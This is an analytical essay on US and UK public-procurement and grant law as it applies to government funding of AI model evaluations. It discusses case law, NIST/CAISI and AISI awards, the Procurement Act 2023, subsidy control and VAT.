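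Judge Stoll dissented, and FWS's own plans gave her some support. They said the crops could be grown by FWS staff, by farmers paid in money, or by farmers paid in crops. She saw no meaningful difference between the two forms of payment. FWS had a duty to look after the birds and would have had to grow their food itself if the farmers had not. She saw the case as essentially the same as the HUD case.

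Wallach gave two reasons for treating the cases differently. The first was that Congress had authorised FWS to assist private farmers, whereas HUD was using the housing agencies to serve someone else. But the Housing Act also refers to assisting states and local governments, and the Federal Circuit had given that little weight. The second reason, that FWS stayed substantially involved in the farming, is even weaker. As GAO told the National Institute of Corrections in 1980, an agency's involvement has no bearing on whether it is buying.

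I find it hard to reconcile the two rulings on their facts. The judges in the HUD case closely examined the agency's budget requests and tender documents and ruled against it, while those in *Hymas* were more willing to accept FWS's account of its mission and ruled in its favor. *Hymas* did not overrule the HUD decision, which a three-judge panel had no power to do. The Supreme Court also refused to hear *Hymas* in 2017, according to the case history in Kellogg Hansen's *Hymas Opening Brief* (2019).

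*Hymas* helps the case for funding the public benchmark in the running example through a grant or cooperative agreement. The agency can argue that developers and universities will use nearly everything it pays for, and that any benefit to its own mission is indirect. It cannot make that argument for the confidential test of the email agent, because it keeps the whole report and acts on it.

Under GAO's 1981 reasoning, an evaluator that sends its results straight to the models' developers is probably a supplier. *Hymas* gives some support for a cooperative agreement if a statute lets the agency assist evaluators. The HUD ruling favors a purchase if the agency has a duty to do the testing or previously did it with its own staff. I would use a contract here because it is safer. Stoll's dissent also suggests checking the agency's internal papers, because a memo that lists "test it ourselves",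 "hire a contractor" and "fund a cooperative agreement" as three ways to get the same report will closely resemble FWS's three ways to grow corn.

### How much an agency's own view counts

Judge Wallach first wrote, as the Federal Circuit had in the HUD case, that the choice between a contract and a cooperative agreement is a question of law, which the court decides without deference. But he then wrote that Congress had "left a gap for agencies to fill" and that judges should be cautious about second-guessing how agencies fill it. Judge Stoll objected that there was no gap, because Congress wrote that an agency "shall use" a procurement contract when its main purpose is to buy.

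Some history supports the majority's view. A Senate committee wrote in 1977 that agencies would only have to "reasonably justify" their choices, and OMB's 1978 guidance promised them flexibility. GAO said in 1980 that it would not question an agency's choice unless it was clearly contrary to the Act. Those statements fit best where the law allows an agency both to buy and to assist, and are harder to apply where the record shows a purchase.

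The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now interpret statutes themselves, although they may still consider an agency's reading. The Court also said that earlier decisions upholding particular agency actions under *Chevron* remain precedent, so *Loper Bright* did not by itself undo the result in *Hymas*. The later statute also supports the farming agreements, and Wallach thought it was clear without any deference.

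The passage about gaps is more vulnerable. Wallach supported it with *Chevron* and a later decision that applied *Chevron*, so an agency would be unwise to depend on it now. A judge deciding what "direct benefit or use" means should consider the agency's interpretation but give it no special weight. Congress expressly authorized NIST to use grants and cooperative agreements, so this matters less for its power to make awards than for showing that a particular evaluation is not a purchase.

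Agencies may still have one argument for deference that never relied on *Chevron*. In its petition in the HUD case, the Justice Department separated the meaning of the Act from the facts about what an agency was trying to do. It cited a 1985 ruling under another statute, in which an appeals court treated an agency's "principal purpose" as an essentially factual matter and reviewed it leniently. *Loper Bright* left lenient review of agencies' factual findings in place. But the Federal Circuit did not take this approach with HUD, and the department could find no appeals court that had expressly worked out how to review an agency's principal purpose under the FGCAA.

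An agency that wants to use this argument needs a record that supports it. For the public benchmark, the agency would write a note before the award in which it names the statute, explains whom it means to help, and describes how it expects to use the benchmark itself. A note that a lawyer writes after a protest arrives will be much weaker evidence, especially if the budget request contradicts it.

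In *Sprint Communications Company, L.P.* (1994), GAO dismissed Sprint's protest against a cooperative agreement that the National Science Foundation had given its rival MCI, a large commercial company, to provide a very fast backbone for a research network. The network served researchers and educators across the country. An agreement is therefore not automatically a purchase because the recipient is commercial. A firm like Scale AI could presumably receive assistance for a public benchmark if the agency had the power to give it.

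Lawyers for an agency that plans to fund a written evaluation report should also read 65 Comp. Gen. 605, a 1986 GAO decision about an agreement between the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, and the National Academy of Sciences. GAO cited it alongside the statutory test in *Energy Conversion Devices, Inc.* (1995).

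## Sorting common AI evaluation jobs under US law

Most AI evaluation jobs are easier to classify than rent subsidies or farming for geese. NIST has made enough awards since 2024 to show how its officials classify this work. It has generally bought the tests its own staff need and used a grant for research meant for the whole field, though its officials may have chosen the wrong instrument.

### A confidential test of a named model for CAISI

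If CAISI hires an evaluator to find out, before a model's release, whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, the job calls for a procurement contract. CAISI chose the model and the question and will use the answer in its own work, so it is acquiring a service for the government's "direct benefit or use", as Title 31 of the U.S. Code puts it.

NIST treated similar work as a purchase. In a notice to possible suppliers, *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025), NIST explained that it was testing frontier models before release and that "the Government has a requirement" for outside help with this "on an as needed basis". It described the services as commercial and ran an open competition.

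On 14 August 2025 NIST chose five suppliers: Battelle, Deloitte, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science, according to its award notice of the same title (2025). Each received a basic ordering agreement, which sets the terms for future orders but commits no money until NIST places one. The agreements run for a year, with four optional years and a ceiling of $3 million. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, a commercial copy of the federal record, lists SecureBio's first order at $331,800, effective 17 October 2025. SecureBio (2026) describes the award as a government contract.

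"Requirement" is a word buyers use, and NIST has used similar language about other things it needs for testing. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*, NIST told companies that CAISI "requires" somewhere to run open-weight models, which anyone can download. An official who wrote that would struggle to argue later that the payment was mainly meant to help the hosting company.

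Under its agreements with frontier labs, CAISI may also share the results with them confidentially so that they can improve their safeguards, as NIST told its advisory committee in March 2026. Sharing them doesn't turn the test into assistance, for the reason GAO gave about the manuals for community action agencies.

CAISI could instead use a grant if the evaluator had already chosen the model for its own study, and CAISI only helped pay for the study and saw the findings when everyone else did. CAISI's statute would also have to cover the study.

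### A private test set that only the agency will use

This is the clearest purchase of the six. The agency needs questions that models haven't seen, pays someone to write them, and keeps them.

In September 2025 NIST ordered work of this kind from Analygence, a small business. HigherGov's *Development of Evaluation Tasks for Assessing Cybersecurity Capabilities of Frontier Models*, which draws on federal contract data, records a one-year order worth up to $2,095,338, with $813,700 committed at the start. NIST limited the competition to small businesses and received two bids. It pays Analygence by the hour, which makes sense when nobody can predict how long it will take to write a hacking task hard enough for the next model.

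This is a purchase because the agency is the only user. Secrecy alone would not make it one, since a secret test set can still serve many people. Suppose a non-profit writes 2,000 virology questions and runs them for any qualified laboratory that asks. It keeps the questions on its own servers because publishing them would be dangerous and would ruin the test. An agency that helps pay for the project is supporting a service for the field, so a grant or cooperative agreement is the likely instrument.

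The technology for sharing tests in this way is still developing. According to ExecutiveGov, CAISI has a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined on methods for evaluating a system when the parties cannot show each other the data, the model or the benchmark. If those methods work, people outside government could use more of the secret test sets, and officials could no longer assume that paying for a secret test set is a purchase.

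### A public benchmark

A public benchmark usually belongs under a grant, or under a cooperative agreement if the agency's scientists will help build it. Either instrument fits best when the evaluator proposed the project and the agency expects developers and universities to be the benchmark's main users.

The word "benchmark" in a project's title doesn't help much in choosing the instrument, and the finished product might not either. NIST's five ordering agreements are for "evaluations and benchmarks", and they are procurement instruments because NIST wanted the benchmarks for its own testing. But the work under a $6 million grant to Carnegie Mellon University, discussed below, includes building a suite of attacks on language models for anyone who needs to test a new one.

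The benchmark becomes a purchase if CAISI orders it to fill a gap in its own tests, even if CAISI later puts the benchmark online. CAISI's research agreements with outside evaluators already let it share its improved versions of their benchmarks, so some tools first made for its own staff will probably reach the public.

### A university centre on measurement methods

A grant is the natural instrument here, and NIST used one for Carnegie Mellon. HigherGov's *CMU/NIST AI Measurement Science & Engineering Cooperative Research Center* classifies the award as a project grant of $6 million for two years from 1 October 2024. The award's stated purpose is collaborative research that improves the country's ability to test modern AI. The planned work includes a taxonomy of threats to language models and better measures of how well a model withstands attack. The research is intended to benefit government,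 industry, academia and the general public.

NIST called the centre's award a grant when it announced it on 24 September 2024, and the phrase "cooperative research center" in the name does not make the award a cooperative agreement. The terms "joint center" and "collaborative research" suggest that NIST might have expected to be substantially involved, which would have called for a cooperative agreement, but the award would be assistance either way.

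A more serious challenge would be that NIST was making a purchase. Its then director, Laurie Locascio, said the centre would "expand NIST's knowledge base and fundamental research capacity in AI", and the announcement added that the work would support NIST's AI Innovation Lab. After the HUD ruling, a challenger could quote both statements. They probably don't make the grant a purchase, since the researchers publish for the field and NIST is one of many beneficiaries. Carnegie Mellon University's *AIMSEC / NIST Acknowledgements* explains how the researchers should credit NIST in their papers, as academics credit any funder.

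Funding the centre would be a purchase if NIST set its tasks, for instance by giving the university a list of measurement problems that CAISI had to solve before its next round of testing.

Readers can learn little about the legal instrument from the word "center". For example, on 22 December 2025 NIST announced that it was "investing $20 million" in two AI centres with MITRE, a non-profit research company. One is for manufacturing and the other is for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattack. NIST called the arrangement a partnership, and readers could easily have taken it for a grant.

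NIST funds both centres through procurement orders. HigherGov's *AI Manufacturing Productivity Cybersecurity Support Services* lists the first order at $9,895,000, starting on 30 September 2025. HigherGov's *AI Economic Security Center Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity Support Services* lists the second at $9,885,000, starting a month later. NIST pays MITRE's costs plus a fixed fee. It placed the orders under an existing contract that MITRE already used to run a federally funded research and development centre on cybersecurity for NIST (MITRE, 2025).

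Much of the stated purpose could have justified a grant or cooperative agreement, since NIST wants American manufacturers to become more productive and adopt AI tools. But the centres will also develop technology evaluations, and NIST already had a contractor whose job was to do research for it. Section 6303(2) allows a contract whichever purpose is considered the main one, so calling a contract a partnership is fairly harmless. An agency that described a grant as buying testing services would be in much more trouble.

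In the funding notice for its AI for Resilient Manufacturing Institute, NIST said it intended to use an "other transaction" but kept open the option of a cooperative agreement. The institute could receive up to $70 million over five years.

### An organisation that passes money to many evaluators

Suppose an agency has $4 million for independent evaluators, approves the winners itself and pays a foundation $200,000 of it to run the funding round. Like HUD, the agency is buying administrative services, so its agreement with the foundation should be a procurement contract. Passing the other $3.8 million to evaluators doesn't make the foundation a grant recipient.

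The agency could also make the grants itself and hire the foundation only for the paperwork. Each evaluator would then have a direct relationship with the agency, and the contract would cover a $200,000 service instead of a $4 million fund. This is tidier, but the agency may not have enough staff to manage perhaps twenty grants.

A grant is the likely instrument if the foundation instead chooses the projects for its own programme and Congress has allowed the agency to support that programme. The issue does not arise with the Carnegie Mellon award, because its record lists no planned subawards (money the university would pass on to other organisations).

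The National Science Foundation (NSF) has worked with private funders as partners, without needing to hire them to distribute federal money. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited researchers to apply to a programme that NSF ran with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The programme was for foundational research on safe and resilient AI systems, the kind of work NSF ordinarily supports with grants. NSF later announced $10.9 million for research under the programme.

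### An evaluator that tests models for developers or the public

Some evaluators already test models for developers who ask, or publish ratings for anyone to read, and want federal money to do more of it. The likely instrument is a grant, or a cooperative agreement if government scientists will join in the testing. For either, the evaluator must be pursuing its own programme, and a statute must let the agency support it.

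The statute may be the harder condition to meet. NIST's power to "support measurement research" plainly covers funding an evaluator to develop a new way to test AI agents. It is a weaker basis for subsidising routine tests that the same evaluator runs for a developer. An official who wants to fund routine testing should look for a clearer power, or limit the grant to work that improves the methods.

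CAISI often works with such evaluators without paying them. Its research or data agreements with METR, RAND, Scale AI and SecureBio give it access to private benchmarks, among other things. SecureBio sells evaluations to CAISI under one agreement and collaborates with it under another. Carnegie Mellon has both a grant and a research or data agreement. An agency has to classify each job separately, even when it already knows the evaluator well.

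If CAISI chose which models the evaluator tested, the award would probably become a purchase, even if the reports went to developers. Signature Science (2025), which also holds an ordering agreement, has offered AI safety services since 2023. It runs human uplift studies and works with developers to look for weaknesses in their models. CAISI is a customer when it orders a study from the company, as a developer would be.

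### When the government and the public both use the results

The hardest cases are tests that an agency needs for its own work and also means to publish. In late 2026 NIST was asking for comments on draft guidance about evaluating uplift, with a deadline of 22 February 2027. Suppose NIST pays a university $800,000 for an uplift study with novices in a laboratory, and NIST will use the findings to revise its guidance while the university publishes them. The choice of instrument then depends on whether NIST is mainly supporting the university's research or buying findings for its own use.

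The argument for a grant is that the government itself would make little use of an uplift study. The study would benefit developers, who could fix a dangerous model, and the public, who would be safer as a result. NIST isn't a regulator, and developers voluntarily let CAISI test their models. NIST publishes guidance for others to follow, and CAISI has published evaluations of models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The farmers' case also supports a grant, because the agency there benefited only indirectly.

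The case for a contract is that guidance and published evaluations are NIST's own products. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the official page of the NIST centre under its new name, lists leading evaluations of American and foreign systems as one of the centre's tasks. If an agency pays an outsider for part of a report and then issues the report in its own name, it has used what it paid for.

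Other parts of the government also use the findings. CAISI leads a task force whose goals include distributing them to national security agencies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* describes an agreement to help evaluate AI for USAi, the platform through which federal agencies adopt AI tools. It is hard to describe a test as mainly a service to the public when it helps the government decide which AI tools to use itself.

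The first argument goes too far if it rests on public safety alone, because it would also justify grants to the manufacturers of weather satellites and fire engines that governments buy for public safety. Section 6304 requires support or stimulation "instead of acquiring" property or services for the government, so the agency must be supporting the recipient's own work.

But the second argument also goes too far if it means that any government use makes an award a purchase. Under section 6303, whether an award is a purchase depends on its principal purpose. NIST expected to learn from Carnegie Mellon's research, as any agency should when it funds research.

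One test is whether the agency would still pay if it could not use the results. If NIST would still pay for the uplift study because the field needs better evidence, the principal purpose is probably support, but if it would cancel the study, it is probably buying. Officials can answer hypothetical questions in their own favor, so they should check the answer against the paperwork. A deadline tied to the guidance, a list of questions drafted by NIST staff and a right to see the results first would all suggest a purchase. A proposal that the university wrote before NIST began drafting the guidance would suggest support.

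On those facts, the $800,000 study could count as either assistance or a purchase, so a contract is the safer choice. If CAISI chooses a model to test for its own assessment, the test is a purchase even if CAISI publishes everything a month later.

Congress can also exempt an activity from the FGCAA. In 1991 it let the Forest Service use cooperative arrangements to print educational materials "notwithstanding" the Act, although printing would normally look like a purchase. A similar provision for AI evaluations would let CAISI fund them through cooperative agreements without having to prove that it was not buying anything.

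### Splitting a mixed project

Suppose a university team asks CAISI for $2 million over two years. The team would spend $1.4 million on research into how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test, and would publish the papers and code. The other $0.6 million would pay for tests at CAISI's request, on up to 12 models of CAISI's choice at $50,000 each. CAISI would receive a private report on each model within three weeks.

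One could reasonably argue for a single grant, because the test in section 6303(1) is the principal purpose "of the instrument" and 70% of the money is for open research. But the section doesn't define the principal purpose as the largest budget line. If CAISI's emails show that it approached the team because it urgently needed the tests, a rival evaluator that lost the chance to compete for $600,000 of work could argue that the research was included to make a purchase look like a grant.

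The proportions can also change. If new models arrived faster than CAISI expected and it asked for ten more tests, the team might take the $500,000 cost out of its research budget. Testing would then account for $1.1 million of the $2 million, and the budget argument would favour the rival.

A cooperative agreement wouldn't solve this, because the government would still be buying the tests. A single contract would probably be lawful, but it would impose supplier rules on $1.4 million of academic research and fit poorly with Part 35 of the FAR.

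The better course is to make two awards. The first is a $1.4 million grant for the research, or a cooperative agreement if CAISI's scientists will work on it. This award should contain no promise to test models on request. The second is a procurement contract for up to $600,000 of tests that includes the three-week deadline and the confidentiality terms. Separate awards also avoid the question of whether section 6308 covers a project paid for from a single budget.

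CAISI then has to keep the grant and the contract separate. If the team spends $120,000 on computing and uses a quarter of it for the tests, $30,000 of the bill belongs to the contract, and the university should include it in the $50,000 price per test. Otherwise the grant would subsidise the university's bid. CAISI should also make sure other bidders can get the grant-funded code when the university's testers do, or a competitor could fairly complain that the university had a head start.

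The university may bid for the tests but might not win, so its research plan should not depend on that income. If another evaluator offers better value, CAISI gets its 12 reports from that evaluator, and the university keeps its $1.4 million for research.

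## Choosing between a grant and a contract in the United Kingdom

In the United Kingdom, the choice between a grant and a contract depends mainly on whether the evaluator supplies something to the government in return for payment. Officials do not have to identify the award's principal purpose. A department can also sign an ordinary contract for evaluation work without following the normal procurement procedure if the work is research that benefits the public, an option American officials mostly lack.

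### What counts as a public contract

Under section 3 of the *Procurement Act 2023*, a public contract is one in which a supplier provides goods, services or works "for pecuniary interest" to a contracting authority, usually a public body. The contract must also reach a financial threshold and not be on the Act's list of exempted contracts. Section 11 requires the authority to award a public contract by one of the Act's procedures, normally a competition. The Act replaced regulations from 2015 when it took effect on 24 February 2025, according to Worcestershire County Council's *The Procurement Act 2023 for Public Contracts*.

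Since 1 January 2026, the threshold for goods and services bought by a central government department has been £135,018, including VAT, the UK's sales tax (UK government, *2026 Threshold amounts*, 2025). At the usual 20% rate, this equals £112,515 before VAT (Scottish Government, *Public procurement*, 2025).

A £500,000 evaluation is far above the threshold. Splitting it into five orders of £100,000 would not bring it below, because an authority normally has to add up contracts it could reasonably have placed as one. It must also count the price of any options, so a £100,000 test with an option to repeat it counts as £200,000. Section 4 forbids an authority from choosing a low estimate to avoid the Act.

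A government can pay an evaluator partly or wholly by letting it collect fees from others. Suppose AISI let five evaluators test new models on its behalf and charge the developers, much as OSHA let companies charge students for safety courses. If the evaluators also risk not recovering their costs, the arrangement is a concession contract under section 8. The threshold is then £5,193,000, but the authority has to count everything the evaluator could expect to earn.

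Grants fall outside the definition because of the words "pecuniary interest". The Cabinet Office's *Guidance on Covered Procurement* says (paragraph 9) that the term is meant to capture "contracts made with profit in mind". It adds that the Act is not intended to capture "purely compensatory or supportive arrangements, such as grants", because including them might make it harder for the government to run support schemes. If AISI pays a university's costs on the university's own project, it has probably not made a public contract.

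Profit cannot be the only test, though, because a non-profit evaluator that tests a department's email agent at cost is still supplying a service for money. Schedule 2 supports this reading, since it exempts fire safety, search and rescue and several other emergency services when a non-profit organisation provides them. Parliament would hardly have needed that exemption if work done without profit could never be a public contract. An official who relies on paragraph 9 should therefore be able to show both that the money supports the evaluator's project and that the evaluator makes no profit on it.

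### Signs of a grant and signs of a contract

Departments also have to follow the UK government's rules on grants, *Government Functional Standard GovS 015* (2021), under which a grant should further a policy but should not otherwise give the funder "a direct economic benefit". The funder usually pays after seeing evidence of what the recipient has spent, and can reclaim the money if the recipient misuses it. Officials have to record why they chose a grant over alternatives such as a commercial contract.

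*Managing Public Money*, the UK Treasury's manual for departments, says that "Grants should not be confused with contracts." A public body gives a grant as a matter of policy, not in return for services. The Treasury revised the manual in April 2026, but its description of the changes, which govukdiff (2026) recorded, does not mention the annex on grants.

"Direct economic benefit" seems narrower than the American phrase "direct benefit or use", and GovS 015 lists "informing public policy" among the purposes of grants. The £800,000 uplift study that NIST might want for its guidance was a hard case under US law, partly because NIST would use the findings. A British department could more easily justify a grant for a similar study, provided that the university had designed it for its own reasons and would publish it. The case for a grant would be weaker if the department had written the research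 questions and wanted the answers first.

Lawyers look for more practical signs, such as what happens to the money. According to *Grant vs contract*, a set of slides by Markham and Brennan (2023) for the law firm Gowling WLG, a supplier may make a profit, keep any surplus and spend its payment freely. A grant recipient normally receives only enough to cover its costs, has to spend the money on the agreed project, and may have to return what is left.

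They also note that the authority can sue a supplier that fails to deliver under a contract. Under a grant, it can recover misused money but has no remedy merely because the project missed its objective. Their examples of a direct economic benefit include access to specialists, intellectual property, and services that the authority would usually provide itself. A department that wants an evaluator's biologists on call, or wants to own the test questions, should therefore expect to sign a contract.

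These signs are less reliable than they used to be. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins points out that grant agreements have become stricter, with more performance measures, and now look more like contracts. The National Audit Office's *Choose a funding channel* also warns that officials may use the word "grant" for some funding agreements that are legally and practically indistinguishable from contracts.

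The most useful questions come from the Scottish Government's *Scottish Public Finance Manual*. The manual doesn't bind departments in London, and the 2023 Act excludes most devolved Scottish bodies, but the questions work just as well for those departments. One is whether the authority would need to pay someone else, or do the work itself, if the provider stopped halfway. If so, the authority is probably buying, because it needs the work finished and doesn't just want it finished, as every funder does.

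Suppose a British department were paying for the same two £500,000 projects. If the evaluator abandoned the test of the email agent, the department would still have to decide whether to let the agent read staff email, so it would need another tester. If the evaluator abandoned the public benchmark, the department would want its unspent money back, but its own work could continue. The test therefore calls for a contract, while a grant suits the benchmark. The question of what the department would do if the evaluator quit is easier to answer honestly than one about motives, because officials can usually say what they would do next.

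### An argument over the missing word

The Procurement Act does not expressly exclude grants, and Trowers & Hamlins considered whether some of its provisions might apply to them. Most of the Act's duties apply to "covered procurement", meaning public contracts, so they do not affect a true grant. But some apply to "procurement", which section 1 defines as the award, entry into and management of "a contract". The Act does not define "contract", and the parties to a grant often sign one, so these duties might apply to some grants.

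If that argument succeeded, a department awarding grants would need to have regard to the government's national procurement policy statement. It might also owe some duties to suppliers from countries that have procurement treaties with the UK. An evaluator from one of those countries could then object if AISI excluded it from a grant scheme for British organisations.

Statements in Parliament suggest that nobody intended this. But courts generally consult such statements only when a statute is ambiguous, and Trowers & Hamlins doubted that the Act is. The firm still expected a court to keep grants outside the Act altogether, because the judge in a recent case, *Parkingeye*, found Cabinet Office guidance on the Act persuasive.

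The guidance may be weaker support than it appears, because paragraph 9 explains "pecuniary interest", a term that section 1 does not use. Section 5 provides a better argument. Parliament defined even a contract below the threshold as a supply for pecuniary interest, which suggests that it had buying in mind throughout. Trowers & Hamlins thought the question unlikely to trouble authorities much in practice, and saw a greater danger in calling a purchase a grant.

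### Research contracts without the full procedure

An American agency buying research comes closest to avoiding the FAR by using an "other transaction". British departments have a more general option. Paragraph 22 of Schedule 2 to the Procurement Act, which derives from EU law, exempts contracts for research and development services if the authority intends them "to be for, or to result in, benefit to the public".

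The exemption covers four activities:

- research to gain new scientific or technical knowledge with no particular use in view
- research aimed mainly at producing such knowledge for a particular objective
- development that uses existing knowledge to create new products, processes or services, or to improve existing ones substantially
- the manufacture and testing of prototypes

The contract must not also provide for goods or works, and the services must not include making tools for manufacture or developing industrial processes.

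A department that uses the exemption does not have to run a competition under the Act. Like any other customer, it can still specify the work, set a deadline, withhold payment for a poor report and sue if the evaluator doesn't deliver. This makes the exemption attractive when the department wants a public benchmark by a fixed date, since a grant would give it much less power to insist on that date.

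The exemption can apply even if the public is not the only or main beneficiary. The UK government's *Guidance* on exempted contracts describes programmes that benefit the market as a whole and "for which the authority itself has no requirements". But it presents such programmes as an option, and the statute does not limit the exemption to them. A department could therefore probably use the exemption for a benchmark that it also plans to run. Publishing the results would be good evidence that the benchmark was intended to benefit the public.

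Much evaluation work counts as research or development. A study of how to tell when a model is hiding its abilities is research with a particular objective, and so is an uplift study with novices in a laboratory. Building a new benchmark should qualify as research or as development, depending on how much of it is new. The confidential test of the email agent fits these categories poorly because it applies known attacks to one product to inform one department's decision.

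Routine testing also does not count as research. A sensible criterion is whether the work should teach the field anything beyond the score of the model tested. Suppose a department already has a good test for agent hijacking and pays a firm £40,000 a month to run it on each new model. This work would not meet the criterion, and at £480,000 a year the department would need to follow the Act's normal procedures. The firm could argue that every run produces new technical knowledge about a model, but by that reasoning an annual boiler inspection would also be research.

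An evaluator would have a weak case for an exemption if it argued instead that a model awaiting release is a prototype. The Act refers to "the manufacture and testing of prototypes", which more naturally describes a team developing something than an outsider checking another company's model.

The ban on goods could unexpectedly exclude some projects from the exemption. If a university uses its own laboratory for an uplift study, it is supplying a service. If the contract also requires it to buy £30,000 of equipment and hand it over to the department, the contract provides for goods and loses the exemption. The Act does not define "goods", so it is less certain whether a benchmark's software counts. The department could avoid the problem by having the evaluator publish the code.

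Some contracts combine research with routine testing. For example, a university might spend £450,000 of a £600,000 contract developing a new test and the other £150,000 running older tests on models that the department picks. Under paragraph 7 of Schedule 2, a contract is not exempt if its main part would not qualify for an exemption and the authority could reasonably buy that part separately. The main part here is research, which would qualify, so the rule does not remove the exemption. If the proportions were reversed, the rule probably would remove it.

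This is less strict than the approach to a mixed project in the United States, where two awards were better. Two contracts may still be wise in Britain, because a commercial tester that wanted the £150,000 job could argue that the university's contract as a whole was not for research services.

A department that wants to buy the finished product as well as the research has other options. The guidance mentions a separate ground for directly awarding a contract for prototypes and development, and this ground is wider than the exemption. The department can also run a competition that includes a research phase and buy the result at the end.

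An authority can decide under paragraph 25 of Schedule 2 that a contract should not be subject to all or part of the Act, in the interests of national security. The Act does not define national security, but the guidance says it may include cyber security and countering terrorism. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen might qualify if bidders would have to see dangerous or classified details. The authority cannot use the exemption for its own economic advantage, and the Cabinet Office strongly advises it to record the security risks and its reasons when it makes the decision.

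### The power to pay, and subsidy control

*Managing Public Money* normally requires specific legislation for a grant, as well as money in the spending plans that Parliament approves. For AISI, that legislation is section 5 of the Science and Technology Act 1965, which its example grant agreement cites as the basis for payments. Section 5 lets the Secretary of State, with the Treasury's consent, pay for "carrying on or supporting scientific research", for spreading the results and for furthering their practical application.

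Unlike the verbs in NIST's statutes, this wording does not distinguish grants from purchases. It covers both carrying on research and supporting it, so an official has to classify the award by other means. The section does limit what AISI can fund. Developing a new method for measuring persuasion is plainly scientific research. It is harder to argue that the section covers paying an evaluator to run a standard test for any developer who asks, although AISI might say that this furthers the practical application of earlier research.

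A grant may also be a subsidy. Markham and Brennan set out four conditions, all of which must be met. The assistance must come from public resources. It must give an economic advantage to one or more enterprises. It must favour those enterprises over others in producing goods or providing services. And it must affect, or be able to affect, competition or investment within the UK, or trade or investment between the UK and another country.

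Suppose AISI gives £500,000 to a company that sells cyber evaluations, and the company uses it to build a test that it will offer to paying customers. Its competitors would have to build such a test with their own money, so this looks like a subsidy. A grant is less likely to be a subsidy if a university uses it for open research and makes the code available to everyone. Even then, AISI has to consider the subsidy control rules before it makes the award, as the UK government's *Minimum Requirement Six* (2025) instructs all departments to do. A grant that is a subsidy can still be lawful, but it must comply with those rules or fall under an exemption.

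A contract at a fair price is less likely to be a subsidy, because the supplier gives something of equal value in return. Competition helps show that the price is fair. A department that uses the research exemption to choose an evaluator without competition lacks that evidence, so it should keep other proof that it did not overpay.

### VAT on a £500,000 award

According to GovS 015, grants are outside the scope of VAT. A supplier usually has to charge VAT on a contract, even one under the research exemption, which only exempts the contract from procurement rules. On a price of £500,000 plus VAT, the department pays £600,000. If it has only £500,000 in total, the price before VAT can be at most £416,667, and the other £83,333 is VAT.

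The grant is not quite as generous as this suggests, because the evaluator pays VAT on its own purchases. Suppose it needs £100,000 of computing, which costs £120,000 with VAT. A supplier with a taxable contract can normally reclaim the £20,000 from HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority. An evaluator that does the work under a grant may not be able to, in which case the tax comes out of the grant. (If the evaluator can reclaim it, *Minimum Requirement Six* does not allow it to charge the tax to the grant as well.)

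| | Contract, £500,000 including VAT | Grant of £500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| VAT on the award | £83,333 | None |
| Paid to the evaluator, after that VAT | £416,667 | £500,000 |
| VAT on computing that the evaluator cannot reclaim | None | £20,000 |
| Left for the work | £416,667 | £480,000 |

The grant therefore pays for £63,333 more work from the same budget, so both sides have a reason to prefer a grant. This is a problem if the department is really buying something. For taxpayers as a whole, the saving is smaller than it looks because VAT goes back to the government. Departments can also recover the VAT on some services they buy, which narrows the difference further.

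If HMRC decides that the £500,000 "grant" was payment for a service, and the agreement does not let the evaluator add VAT, the evaluator could owe £83,333 in VAT after it has already spent the money. It might then be able to reclaim the £20,000 of VAT on its computing, leaving a bill of £63,333. If the agreement does let it add VAT, the department has to pay another £100,000. A small non-profit should check whether the agreement lets it add VAT before signing.

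### What AISI has bought and what it has funded

AISI uses both instruments. Its main published awards for outside evaluation and research are below.

| Date | Recipient | Instrument | Value | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Pattern Labs | Contract | £195,434, later £293,151 | Cyber evaluation and advice |
| October 2024 | Smarter Society | Contract | £2.3 million | Running a fund to source outside evaluations |
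| December 2024 | Capgemini | Contract | £1.875 million | Support for developing evaluations |
| Opened March 2025 | Challenge Fund researchers | Grants | £50,000 to £200,000 each | Research on safe and secure AI |
| July 2025 | Rethink Priorities UK | Contract | £5 million | Research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous abilities |
| Closed to applicants September 2025 | Alignment Project researchers | Grants | £15 million programme | Research on keeping advanced AI safe |

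The £5 million contract is the clearest example of a purchase. AISI's department wrote in the official notice, Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), that the work would "support key decision-makers" on AI security risks and how to reduce them. The department received 18 tenders, 13 from small or medium-sized firms, and signed with Rethink Priorities UK on 1 July 2025. Quality counted for 70% of the score, price for 20% and social value for 10%. The department had first estimated the contract's value at £2.5 million, and the notice gives no reason why it doubled.

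The notice classes the contract as "research services", so AISI might have had a case for using the research exemption, at least for the parts that developed new methods. Instead, it held a competition through an existing dynamic purchasing system, a list of approved suppliers that a department can invite to bid. The competition drew 18 tenders, and getting that many bids is a reason a department might hold one even when it could argue that the law doesn't require it.

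AISI's first contract in the table was less open. In January 2024 it gave Pattern Labs, an American company, a direct award for "Cyber Evaluation, Safeguarding Analysis and Advisory work", according to a notice on Contracts Finder (2024), another government website for contracts. By April it had raised the value by half. The notice doesn't include a legal ground for the direct award. The older regulations applied then. Today the same contract would be above the threshold, so it would need an exemption or one of the Act's grounds for direct award. The research exemption would be doubtful, because general advice to officials is not research.

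The Smarter Society contract is a British example of the intermediary problem. Contracts Finder (2025) describes it as a contract to administer AISI's evaluation fund from October 2024 to March 2025. Hiring an administrator is a purchase, much as it was when HUD hired housing agencies. GovS 015 tells departments to follow commercial rules when they hire a commercial agent to make grants for them. The notice does not separate the administrator's fee from any money the administrator passed on to evaluators.

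Contracts were also the natural instrument for paying the evaluators. The notice states that AISI "needs to source external evaluations" in order to "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite", which describes a buyer buying for its own use. By the Scottish test, AISI needed the work and would have had to look elsewhere if an evaluator had dropped out. An agreement that called those payments grants would therefore have been open to challenge.

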